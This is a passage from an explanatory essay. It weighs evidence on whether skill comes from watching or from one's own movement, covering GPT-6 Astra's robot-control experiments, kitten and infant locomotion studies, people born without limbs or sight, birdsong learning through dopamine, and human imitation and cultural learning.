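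OpenAI's own documents don't confirm Vedder's account. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It doesn't mention first-person video or teleoperation, and OpenAI left the box for other types of data unticked. Robot joint readings might have belonged there, although a developer could also write them out as text. The company does say that it obtained private datasets, including video, from third parties, but it gives almost no detail about them, so Vedder could still be right.

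OpenAI adds that the training data include audiovisual material "used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations". If this applies to most of the video, Astra learned more from descriptions of events than from watching them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers only to "diverse datasets" and to reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also omits robotics from the strengths it lists at the start.

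If Vedder is right, these experiments test what a model can learn from large-scale observation, including from records of robots that people controlled, and they provide little evidence about learning from text alone. They would support LeCun's view that watching can supply much of what a machine needs to act in the physical world. They would also show a limit of watching, since Astra remained poor at precise and dexterous movement.

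If he is wrong, the ability must have come from other material or from practice at other tasks. One possible source is computer use, in which a model finds a button in a screenshot, moves the pointer to it and checks the next screenshot. This is much like guiding a gripper with a camera. OpenAI has not said whether Astra practised computer use by reinforcement learning, or whether it practised in robot simulators, so we can't safely attribute its skill to observation alone. GPT-5.5 scored under 1%, which suggests that reading a great deal about the world is not enough.

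### Learning from an example

Astra succeeded less often when it was given a demonstration, whereas a person who can't do something often improves after watching it once. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on 340 combinations of task and starting layout. It succeeded in 22.9% of them without a demonstration, 17.9% when given images and gripper positions from a successful attempt in a different layout, and 12.9% when given a written description of that attempt.

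The images turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If demonstrations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so the net drop in successes could be chance. The written descriptions turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, which is very unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right for the other layout but wrong for its own, but they did not test this.

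Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result in October, in a study of more than 2,000 trials. On a real robot, a single demonstration of a similar task raised success from 10 of 25 attempts to 20 of 25. In one task, the robot had to grasp a mango with a peach in the way, and the mango fit in the gripper only if the robot turned its wrist. Astra failed all five attempts without a demonstration and succeeded in three of five with one. On simulated tasks that required careful turning and positioning, demonstrations raised success from 11.1% to 50%.

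Another test, on five simulated tasks, compared different forms of demonstration. Astra succeeded 64% of the time both without help and after seeing frames from a video. Its success rate rose to 82% when the frames came with a record of the robot's movements, and to 86% when a written description was added as well. With only the first and last frames, it succeeded 46% of the time. As in Minecraft, images were much more useful together with the actions that produced them.

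This doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the image demonstrations in Zhang and colleagues' test also included gripper positions. The tasks may be part of the reason. A demonstration can show that the wrist has to turn, but it can't make Astra accurate to a millimetre. On the RoboDojo tasks that Astra had always failed in the matched trials, it succeeded in only two of 150 attempts when given demonstrations with images. Zhou and colleagues reached 26.92% on all of RoboDojo with demonstrations, but they also gave Astra information about the cameras and used different software, so the demonstrations may not explain the result.

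### Reusing its own experience

Astra can also learn from its own past actions. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a team at Huawei had it drive a simulated robot across a lobby and press a lift button. It succeeded every time, so the researchers measured how long it took. The table gives the average time over three trials for each kind of help.

| What Astra received from an earlier success | Average time |
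|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,025 seconds |
| Its own written summary | 878 seconds |
| The summary and camera images | 851 seconds |
| The summary, images, and a matching record of movements | 321 seconds |

The full record cut the time by 68.6%. The smaller gains from the summary and images were too inconsistent to rely on. Astra reused the arm position that had worked before, then adjusted it using what the cameras showed. The record still cut the time by about 60% when the robot started up to a metre from its original position. A record from the simulator also halved the average time on a real robot. That result again comes from only three trials, in which touching the button counted as success.

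Detailed information about the robot's body helped in a similar way. Files giving the robot's exact shape and the positions of its cameras cut the average time by 57.4%, while a description in words did not help. So Astra could calculate from the files some of what it would otherwise have had to find out by moving.

In an experiment closer to practice, Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program to play the piano with two simulated hands, read a list of the notes played, and revise the program. After 33 attempts, its two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.90 out of 1, about the same as a policy trained by reinforcement learning. An excerpt from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program also scored 0.90 on a C major scale that Astra had not practised, but 0.56 on a D major scale, which uses black keys.

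Astra's weights did not change during any of this. The recorded movements and the program contained what it learned, so another copy of the model could start from them, even when the skill is hard to describe in words.

### Teaching a small model to move

OpenAI has since moved further towards general models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that the company closed its separate robotics team in November, partly because of Astra's results in simulation. A 2026 study suggests that a robot may not need such a large model if it can practise.

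In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. In 95% of simulated scenes, its plan named the right objects, destination and order. But only 36% of its movement commands were correct, and about a third specified positions that the arm could not reach.

The researchers had the model practise 40 simple tasks in simulation, such as grasping and stacking. They first fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning with partial credit for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. At the start, the model never succeeded at some tasks, so a program returned to promising moments in its failed attempts and tried different continuations. The model had no demonstrations from a stronger AI and no data from real robots.

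After this practice, 85% of its movement commands were correct. It still chose the same objects, destination and order as the original model in more than 90% of scenes, so practice had changed its movements much more than its understanding of the tasks. On ten real tasks, it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with five for the original model. Astra also succeeded in 29, but took almost three times as long and cost 17 times as much.

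Astra's success depended heavily on the software around it. Pikus and colleagues' software measured the positions of objects with depth cameras and passed them to the model. With Robocurve's software, Astra succeeded in only 11 of 30 attempts at the same tasks. Some failures in other tests that look like poor motor control may therefore be due to poor information about the scene.

The small model learned which actions to choose from pretraining on other people's data, and gained most of its ability to carry them out through its own practice. It practised only in simulation, but the skills carried over to real arms. However, Astra also nearly always succeeded at these tasks, and the robots had simple grippers. Nobody has yet shown that the same 40 exercises would teach a general model to turn a block between a robot hand's fingers.

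## Kittens, infants and people born without limbs: is one's own movement necessary?

GPT-6 Astra could often work out what a robot task required without having practised it. But it had learned from material produced by people, who grow up with bodies. Human understanding of objects and space might depend on years of crawling, reaching and falling. If so, a machine that learns from people relies on experience it never had. Researchers have studied whether this understanding requires such experience in animals kept from moving, in infants before and after they learn to crawl, and in people who have lacked a limb or a sense since birth.

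### A normal cause or a necessary one

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people handle everyday situations through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody can fully write down as rules. He was criticising programs that followed written rules, so his argument has less force against a policy learned from examples. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that researchers should start with machines that act in the physical world and sense it directly instead of relying on a detailed internal model.

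*The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Linda Smith and Michael Gasser, 2005) describes the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence emerges as an agent senses and acts in an environment. It draws six lessons from babies for people who build intelligent machines. Babies combine several senses, develop in stages, use the physical world as an aid to thought, explore without a goal, learn with help from adults, and learn a language. Smith and Gasser think this start in life is crucial to humans' flexible, inventive intelligence. Their claim covers other people and language as well as movement.

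In one of their examples, nine-month-olds who see a toy inside a clear plastic box reach straight for it and hit the plastic. They do better with an opaque box, because they look for the opening. Researchers gave some eight-month-olds clear buckets to play with at home and gave others opaque ones. A month later, the babies who had clear buckets quickly found the opening in a clear box, while the others failed. Both groups handled buckets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a baby could learn the same thing by watching someone else's hand hit the plastic.

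Saying that an ability depends on movement can mean that movement is a normal cause of it. Children who move themselves about are then more likely to have the ability by a given age than they would otherwise be. In the notation from the lamp and the gate, this means

P(ability | do(movement)) > P(ability | do(no movement))

It can also mean that movement is necessary, so that the probability on the right is zero at any age. One person who has the ability without the movement disproves this, but doesn't disprove that movement is normally a cause of the ability. A difference between two groups of children can support the claim that movement is normally a cause, but it can't establish that movement is necessary.

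Some philosophers and psychologists, known as enactivists, hold that activity is part of perceptual learning itself as well as a cause of it. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) defend this view in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, but they count shifts of attention and a paralysed patient's use of a brain-computer interface as activity. By their definition, a learner must be active to learn to perceive, but need not move its limbs.

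### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Held and Hein put ten pairs of kittens, raised mostly in the dark, in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair wore a harness at one end of a pivoting bar and could walk around. The other rode in a small box at the opposite end, with its feet off the floor. When the first kitten walked or turned, the mechanism moved the second the same way, so both saw much the same thing. Each pair spent three hours a day in the carousel.

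Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use what they saw. A normal kitten stretches out its paws when somebody lowers it towards a table. It also avoids the deep side of a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked did both, but the carried kittens did not stretch out their paws and showed no sign of telling the shallow side from the deep one. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens passed the tests too.

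Bermejo and colleagues describe a follow-up in which each kitten served as its own control. It used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. It later passed the tests when using the first eye and failed them when using the other. Weak legs or general timidity can't explain this, because either would have affected the kitten whichever eye it used.

However, lack of attention might explain this result, since a kitten that controls nothing may stop looking. Later researchers let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, although they had not walked about in the light. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not tell the two sides apart. This is strong evidence against the claim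 that a kitten has to walk to learn about depth, though all these kittens could still move their heads.

Being carried may also do harm. In another of the follow-ups, kittens that had first been passengers needed more hours of walking to learn to extend their paws than kittens that had always walked. The passengers had perhaps learned that what they saw was unrelated to how their legs moved. If so, the difference between the kittens in the carousel may have come partly from the passengers' misleading experience, and not only from their lack of movement.

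The tests measured behaviour, so they can't show what the carried kittens saw. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that they may have seen exactly what the walkers saw but had not learned to connect it to their own movements. Their quick recovery fits this explanation. The carousel experiment is therefore much better evidence about how kittens learn to guide their limbs by sight than about how they learn to see.

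Held's experiments on adults have a similar history. People looked at their hand through a prism that shifted the image sideways, then tried to mark the position of a target. They learned to correct for the shift if they had moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter had moved it for them. Several later studies, however, found no difference between the two conditions, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. Bermejo and colleagues report that researchers of the period concluded that one's own movement helps but isn't essential.

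### Crawling and the fear of heights

Human infants allow a better test, because they start to crawl at different ages. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews decades of such research. Mothers consistently report that babies who have just begun to crawl go straight over the edge of a bed. Two to four weeks later, the same babies avoid drops. Laboratory tests on the visual cliff show the same change.

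The babies can already see depth before they can crawl. At six months, they hold out their arms when somebody lowers them towards the shallow side of the cliff but not towards the deep side. They also don't seem to learn caution from falling, since babies who have fallen more are hardly more cautious, if at all. Anderson and colleagues favour an explanation with four steps.

1. When a baby crawls forward, nearby surfaces stream backwards at the edges of its view.
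2. With practice, the baby comes to rely on this streaming to sense its own movement and keep its balance.
3. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surface is far away, so the streaming almost stops.
4. The baby's eyes and its sense of balance now disagree, and it feels unsteady and becomes wary.

The third step is a matter of geometry. If a baby moves at speed v and a surface lies at a distance d directly below its eyes, the surface sweeps past at an angular speed of

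ω = v / d

If the baby crawls at 0.3 metres per second with its eyes 0.3 metres above the floor, the floor sweeps past at about 57 degrees per second. On the visual cliff, where the floor appears to drop by a further 1.2 metres, the rate falls to about 11 degrees per second.

To test whether moving causes the change, researchers put babies who could not yet crawl in motorised carts that the babies drove with a joystick. In one study, the researchers chose at random which babies got to drive. They then sat all the babies in a small room and slid its side walls back and forth. The babies who had driven swayed with the walls more than those who had not. In a second study, the drivers' hearts sped up more when somebody lowered them onto the deep side of the cliff than onto the shallow side. Only drivers who swayed strongly with the walls showed this sign of wariness, as the explanation predicts.

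This is good evidence that moving oneself is a normal cause of wariness of heights. The same study also gives evidence that it isn't a necessary one, because among babies who hadn't practised in the cart, those who responded more to the moving walls tended to be warier. Anderson and colleagues accept that infants can become wary in other ways, though they think most don't. The cart also shows that the movement needn't involve the legs. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* suggests that the cart works because the baby controls it and needs little effort to balance, which leaves attention for the surroundings.

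Other species may rely less on experience. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that most mice placed on a raised platform for the first time climbed or jumped down from heights under 5 centimetres, but very few did so above 10 centimetres. In the dark, their fear did not vary with height. However, the mice had presumably walked around their cages since infancy, so the experiment doesn't show that the fear develops without movement.

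### Finding a hidden toy

Crawling is also associated with better memory for where things are. If an adult hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, in another, babies of eight or nine months often search in the old place. Anderson and colleagues report a study of babies who were all eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker searched in the new place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move about.

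Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than babies who didn't crawl. Belly crawling takes so much effort that these babies may have had little attention left for their surroundings. In another experiment, researchers hid a toy under one of two cups and then moved the baby to the other side of the table. Hands-and-knees crawlers found the toy 72% of the time, belly crawlers 30% and babies who couldn't crawl 25%. When the experimenter turned the table instead, the groups did equally well. The hands-and-knees crawlers therefore had an advantage only when the baby's own position changed, as it does during crawling.

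Smith and Gasser write that putting babies in walkers makes them search correctly sooner, which would mean that movement causes the improvement. Anderson and colleagues are more careful, saying that nobody had yet shown this by experiment, although researchers had done so for babies' responses to heights. Babies who crawl early may differ from others in ways that also help them search.

### Seventeen falls an hour

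Learning to walk takes a great deal of practice. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues at New York University filmed more than 130 infants at play. Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. In six hours of activity a day, they would take 14,208 steps and fall 102 times, the figures given in the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*. They would take about five million steps a year.

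The practice is also varied, because infants wander along curved paths and keep stopping and starting. *Variety Wins* trained simulated football-playing robots on paths that infants had walked, and they beat robots trained on straight lines, circles and squares. But what infants learn can be surprisingly narrow. Adolph found that experienced crawlers slide carefully down a steep slope, but a few weeks later, as new walkers, many of them step over the edge and have to be caught. They evidently learn what they can do with a particular way of moving, and much less about slopes in general.

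These counts show how much practice ordinary infants get. We don't know how much they need, because nobody has tested how well a child would walk after a tenth of the steps. Some practice is unavoidable in learning to walk, but to find out whether it matters to the rest of the mind, we have to look at studies of children who can't get it.

### Children who cannot move themselves

Spina bifida, in which the spine does not close properly before birth, often delays crawling. Anderson and colleagues describe seven infants with the condition who began to move about when they were between 8.5 and 13.5 months old. Every month, researchers hid a toy in one of two places and tested whether the infants could find it. They found it in 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. They were also older by then, but the improvement followed the start of crawling, which came at different ages.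 All seven could see, hear and use their hands throughout.

Older people with spina bifida can have trouble finding their way. In one study, nine young adults with the condition took longer to learn a route from a car than nine able-bodied people did, and noticed fewer landmarks. Those who could walk did better than those who used wheelchairs. But spina bifida can affect the brain as well as the legs, and more severe forms may affect both more, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of limited movement from those of brain differences.

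An experiment with healthy children avoids this difficulty. Children aged four to six toured a large room containing hidden objects and later had to find them again. Some walked by themselves, some walked with an adult leading them, some sat in a wheelchair while an adult chose the route, and some sat in the wheelchair and told the adult where to go. The children who walked freely and those who gave directions did best, so the benefit came from choosing the route rather than from walking. By the definitions used for machines, the children who gave directions from the wheelchair were exploring, even though an adult pushed them.

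Spinal muscular atrophy provides a stronger test than spina bifida, because it weakens the muscles and largely spares the brain. Children with its intermediate form can usually sit but never walk unaided. In *Spatial cognition in young children with spinal muscular atrophy* (2002), James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer found that such children were as good at searching for hidden objects as healthy children of the same age. This counts against the idea that a child has to crawl or walk to learn where things are, although these children could still learn about space in other ways, by looking around, using their hands and asking adults to take them places.

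Some therapists now give toddlers with motor disabilities small powered vehicles so that the children can explore earlier. *Promoting agency and communication through powered mobility* repeatedly measured a single group of such toddlers. Without a comparison group, the study can't easily separate the effect of driving from ordinary development.

### Recognising actions one has never performed

When people watch somebody use their hands, parts of their own brains that control hand movements become active. Some neuroscientists concluded that we understand an action by silently imitating it, which they call motor simulation. If they are right, people born without hands should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs.

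In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) studied five people born without normal upper limbs to test whether understanding hand actions requires being able to perform them. The five participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered hand actions normally across eight experiments, according to *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception*, a conference abstract on the same work.

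A larger study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), has since changed part of that conclusion. It added three more people born without upper limbs and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs. In the first test, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that got longer at each step until they recognised the action. The people born without upper limbs needed a median of 4.3 steps and the others 4.7.

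In the second test, participants saw an actor only as 12 moving dots. Of the eight people born without normal arms, the seven who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm and hand actions, compared with 14 for people with typical limbs. On actions that didn't depend on the arms, these seven scored 18 and people with typical limbs scored 17. The eighth person, who had neither normal arms nor legs, did worse on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same arm and hand actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them, averaging above 19 out of 20. So people can recognise an action under normal conditions without ever having performed it, but having performed it seems to help when there is little to see.

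The eight people described as "born without upper limbs" had quite different bodies. Three had no arms or hands. One had fully working hands attached just below the shoulders, and others had shortened limbs or a few fingers. Most could also use their feet, and people without hands often learn to eat and write with their feet. The eight knew what it is to grasp something or reach a goal, even if they had never done it with a normal hand.

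Similar evidence comes from people born with facial paralysis. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* tested 11 of them, and at least two recognised other people's expressions as efficiently as anyone else. Several could not move their eyes from side to side, and some had poor vision, which may partly explain why others had difficulty. Two successes are enough to show that recognising expressions doesn't require silently imitating them, but not that imitation plays no part in people who can do it. *Typically Efficient Lipreading without Motor Simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and colleagues, 2021) found that people whose brains had little or no motor representation of the lips could still lip-read efficiently.

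### Colour without sight

People blind from birth show how much a person can learn from others about things they cannot see. They don't test whether movement is necessary, because they can walk, reach and handle things. Smith and Gasser note that blind children develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children, because sound, touch and movement also carry information about space. Colour is a harder case, because no other sense detects it.

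In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked sighted adults and adults blind from birth about the colours of things. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they reasoned about colour much as the sighted adults did. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Blind people presumably learn this from conversation and reading, which makes it an example of learning by observation alone, though the study doesn't show that they know what yellow looks like.

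Blind children also give words for seeing a meaning based on what they can do. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind three-year-old in *Language and Experience* (1985). When somebody told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had learned how other people use the word, and through her own actions she had come to understand looking as exploring with her hands.

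### A test that nobody can run

The evidence that one's own movement matters is strongest for abilities that connect sight with movement, such as placing a paw, keeping one's balance and being wary at an edge. The evidence is only suggestive for remembering where things are, and attention and choice may matter more there than the limbs. The people who lacked the relevant limb or sense still did well at recognising ordinary hand actions and reasoning about colour.

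None of these people had lived without acting. According to *Can slow and (un)steady still win the race?*, a foetus first moves its legs around the 14th week of pregnancy. A baby who can't crawl still turns its eyes, cries and learns what brings an adult. Even a child with very severe paralysis can usually affect other people in some way, and those people act on the child's behalf.

Somebody who had never acted would also be nearly impossible to test. Almost every experiment here needed the subject to reach, step, speak or point. Researchers could measure heart rate or brain activity instead, but they would learn little about whether the person could reason or pursue a goal. Human cases can therefore show that a mind develops without hands, without walking or without sight, but not whether one could develop without any action. The failure to find a person who developed a mind without acting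 is no evidence that it can't happen.

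## Birdsong, children and human cultures: copying combined with practice

Sutton told Patel that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and trial and error, but none for imitation. An infant may want to make a sound it hears, he said, but nobody tells it which movements produce that sound. Songbirds are a good test of this view because a young bird learns its song from an adult.

### Heard in spring, sung in autumn

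White-crowned sparrows memorise adult song in spring and start to sing in autumn. According to *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, a young sparrow isolated between the two seasons still develops a normal song. It therefore practises from memory, without hearing an adult or being corrected by one.

Konishi (1965), in *The role of auditory feedback in the control of vocalization*, tested whether the memory of adult song is enough by studying sparrows that had heard it but lost their hearing before they began to sing. They could not reproduce the song, while sparrows with normal hearing produced a fair copy. The deaf birds' songs were similarly abnormal whether or not they had heard an adult, so the memory seems to have been useless to a bird that couldn't hear itself. Birds that went deaf after they had learned to sing kept the pattern of their song fairly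 well, so deafness itself didn't stop birds from singing properly.

A young bird hears the adult's song but has no access to the commands that the adult's brain sent to its breathing muscles and vocal organ, so the song isn't a demonstration in the sense used for machines. The young bird can copy only the sound and has to find the movements itself, as humanoid robots do when they learn to track recordings of people.

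### A reward without a trainer

To find the movements by trial and error, the bird needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this as an internal reward function, which the bird must build by comparing what it hears with what it remembers.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, looked for such a signal in six young male zebra finches. These birds memorise an adult's song by about 35 days of age and settle on their own version at around 90. The researchers recorded them from day 61 to day 100 and measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards, in a part of the brain devoted to song. They described each attempt at a syllable with 124 acoustic measurements and calculated how close it came to the way the bird would sing that syllable as an adult.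 The dopamine signal behaved roughly like

δ = q − q̄

where q is the quality of the current attempt and q̄ is a weighted average of the quality of recent ones. Suppose recent attempts were 10 units away from the adult version on average. An attempt 8 units away then gives a δ of +2. A few weeks later, when the average distance has fallen to 6, the same attempt gives −2. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same kind of prediction error, in which the value function supplies the expected quality.

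Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine rose after better attempts at 24 of the 25 syllables they tracked, and fell after worse attempts at all 25. Later the same day, the song tended to move towards the sounds that had come with more dopamine. However, the researchers measured quality against the bird's own later song, not directly against its tutor's. They also only observed dopamine, and they say that showing it causes the learning would require changing it during particular syllables.

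Other experiments make it likely that dopamine helps cause this learning. In earlier work on adult birds, researchers activated the dopamine pathway whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird raised its pitch. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) found that young birds need dopamine signalling to learn their song. The birds practised alone in soundproof rooms, so nobody was rewarding them. When the researchers blocked the signal, the birds still sang a lot, but one of the researchers said in Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025) that learning "basically comes to a halt".

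Sutton is therefore right about the bird's movements, which it learns by trial and error. But the song it tries to produce comes from another bird, and a sparrow that never hears an adult doesn't develop a normal song. His denial that animals imitate is true only if imitation means copying movements. He could reply that this kind of learning is unusual, since Kasdin and colleagues note that only a few groups of animals learn their vocalisations.

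### Do newborns imitate?

Humans are one of those groups, and they copy much more than sounds. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies in their first weeks copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. A baby can't see its own face, so to do this it would need an inborn way to match what it sees to what it does.

The largest study to follow babies over time found no such ability. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks. An adult showed them nine gestures and sounds, and two moving objects, such as a spoon poking through a tube. If babies imitate, they should make a gesture or sound more often after the adult makes it than after any of the other ten displays. They did not do this for any of the nine gestures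 and sounds.

The babies stuck out their tongues more often at an adult doing the same than at a moving object, a hand or a sound, but they did it about as often when the adult opened her mouth or made a happy or sad face. One-week-olds did it significantly more often at the tongue than at the open mouth, so an experimenter who tested only those two gestures at that age might have reported imitation. The difference between the tongue and the happy face was not significant at any age.

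Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listed 11 flaws in the study. Eleven displays in a row may have tired the babies, and only 25 of the 106 completed every test at every age. Newborns can't make some of the sounds, such as "ee". The adult also performed each gesture for at most 30 seconds. In an earlier review, every study that showed a gesture for a minute or more had found imitation, compared with 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that babies imitated the tongue gesture at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls their analysis "statistically liberal".

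Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. None of 13 differences in method, including those that earlier critics had blamed for failures to find imitation, explained the variation, but the researchers' institution helped to explain it. Some laboratories may be doing something right that nobody has identified, or flexible methods of analysis may have produced the effect. Davis's co-authors include Oostenbroek, so this isn't a neutral verdict. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* offers another explanation, that most of the studies that found no effect tested babies more than a week old.

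The dispute matters less for Sutton's claim than it might seem, because a baby that sticks out its tongue when someone else does could already make that movement and hasn't learned a new action. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may begin at six to eight months, which would fit Sutton's remark that infants spend their first half-year just trying things. That timing would still leave most of childhood for learning from others.

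### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children imitate, sometimes more than is useful. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, a demonstrator took a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. Some steps visibly did nothing, such as pushing a stick into an opening cut off from the reward. Chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, while children aged three and four copied everything. Psychologists call this over-imitation. According to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, children do it from about 14 months.

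*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do. People also copy useless steps when nobody seems to be testing them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As each visitor approached, an accomplice posing as another visitor opened the box using both useful and useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched then copied every useless step.

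Researchers disagree about why children copy unnecessary steps. Children may wrongly believe that the steps are necessary, as one account in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* proposes. They may also treat the steps as a custom. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* compares them to clinking glasses before a drink, which also makes no sense to a newcomer.

The chimpanzee at the clear box copies a result, like the songbird. The child copies the actions, which is closer to behaviour cloning, a kind of learning for which Sutton says nature doesn't provide examples. But the child already knows how to push a stick, and it copies the choice and order of familiar actions. It learned to control its hands through its own practice, as infants learn to walk through thousands of steps and many falls.

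### Watching somebody else learn

Watching can also help people control their movements. For *Motor Learning by Observing* (2005), Andrew Mattar and Paul Gribble had people reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushed their hand off course. With practice, people learn to push back by the right amount and reach straight again. Participants who first watched a video of another person learning to do this did better than those whose video showed similar movements but no learning. Those who had watched somebody adapt to a push in the opposite direction did worse, so participants had evidently learned something about the forces from the video.

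The benefit remained when participants did mental arithmetic during the video, but not when they made unrelated arm movements. Mattar and Gribble concluded that watching had engaged the brain's systems for planning and controlling movement. The useful videos showed a beginner making errors and correcting them, like the learning histories on which Laskin and colleagues trained their model to improve from one attempt to the next. The participants had been controlling their arms since infancy, so the experiment doesn't show what somebody without that experience could learn from a video.

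Such a head start is far from mastery. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that experts owe most of their skill to deliberate practice, which is practice designed to improve particular weaknesses. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), which combined 88 studies. The amount of deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games such as chess, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. A later meta-analysis of sport found that it explained only about 1% of the variation among elite athletes.

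Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice, and he found a stronger relationship with a narrower definition. The percentages measure how far practice explains differences between people, not how much of anybody's skill comes from it. If every violinist in an orchestra had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, though none could play without it. This may partly explain the low figure for elite athletes, who have all trained hard. The meta-analyses are therefore evidence against the idea that practice alone makes an expert, but not evidence that anyone becomes an expert by watching. Teachers usually design deliberate practice, so even a pianist working alone relies on what earlier pianists discovered.

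### Skills that nobody could work out alone

Joseph Henrich argues that this dependence on earlier people's discoveries made humans successful. A method such as the Arctic seal hunt improves over many generations, as learners make small adjustments to what they copied. It ends up better than anything one person could have devised, and the people using it may not know why it works.

Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes a case in which experimenting would be dangerous. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. A cook who only boiled the roots would save hours of work and notice no harm, because boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. But the remaining cyanide could poison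 the family over years.

Trial and error is a poor way to learn to detoxify manioc because chronic cyanide poisoning can take years to appear. A family that tested eight processing steps by leaving out one at a time, and waited ten years to judge each result, would need 80 years. Any illness could also have other causes. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian processing methods, and Henrich notes that chronic poisoning was still a problem there centuries later.

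This suggests a possible purpose for over-imitation. Copying a useless step at the puzzle box takes only a few extra seconds. But when people prepare manioc, they can't tell which steps are useless, and a learner who, like the chimpanzees, skipped every step without a visible effect could die from leaving out a necessary one.

Sutton, who considers copying others a small addition to trial and error, told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about the basic mechanisms of learning, since Henrich's hunters still need trial and error to throw a harpoon well, but he seems wrong about what people know. Patel pointed out that humans have gone to the moon and squirrels have not, and a hunter who had to rediscover everything would probably starve first.

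### A tournament for copiers

If copying is so useful, one might expect everyone to copy and nobody to experiment. Rendell et al. (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, studied this problem with a computer tournament that offered a prize of €10,000. It resembled the two levers, but with 100 behaviours instead of two, each with its own payoff. Most paid little and a few paid a lot, and the payoffs changed at random over time. A population of 100 simulated agents lived in this environment, and each agent made one of three moves per round:

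- Innovate: learn a new behaviour, chosen at random, and exactly what it pays.
- Observe: learn a behaviour that another agent is performing, and roughly what it pays. Sometimes the agent copies the wrong behaviour by mistake.
- Exploit: perform a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

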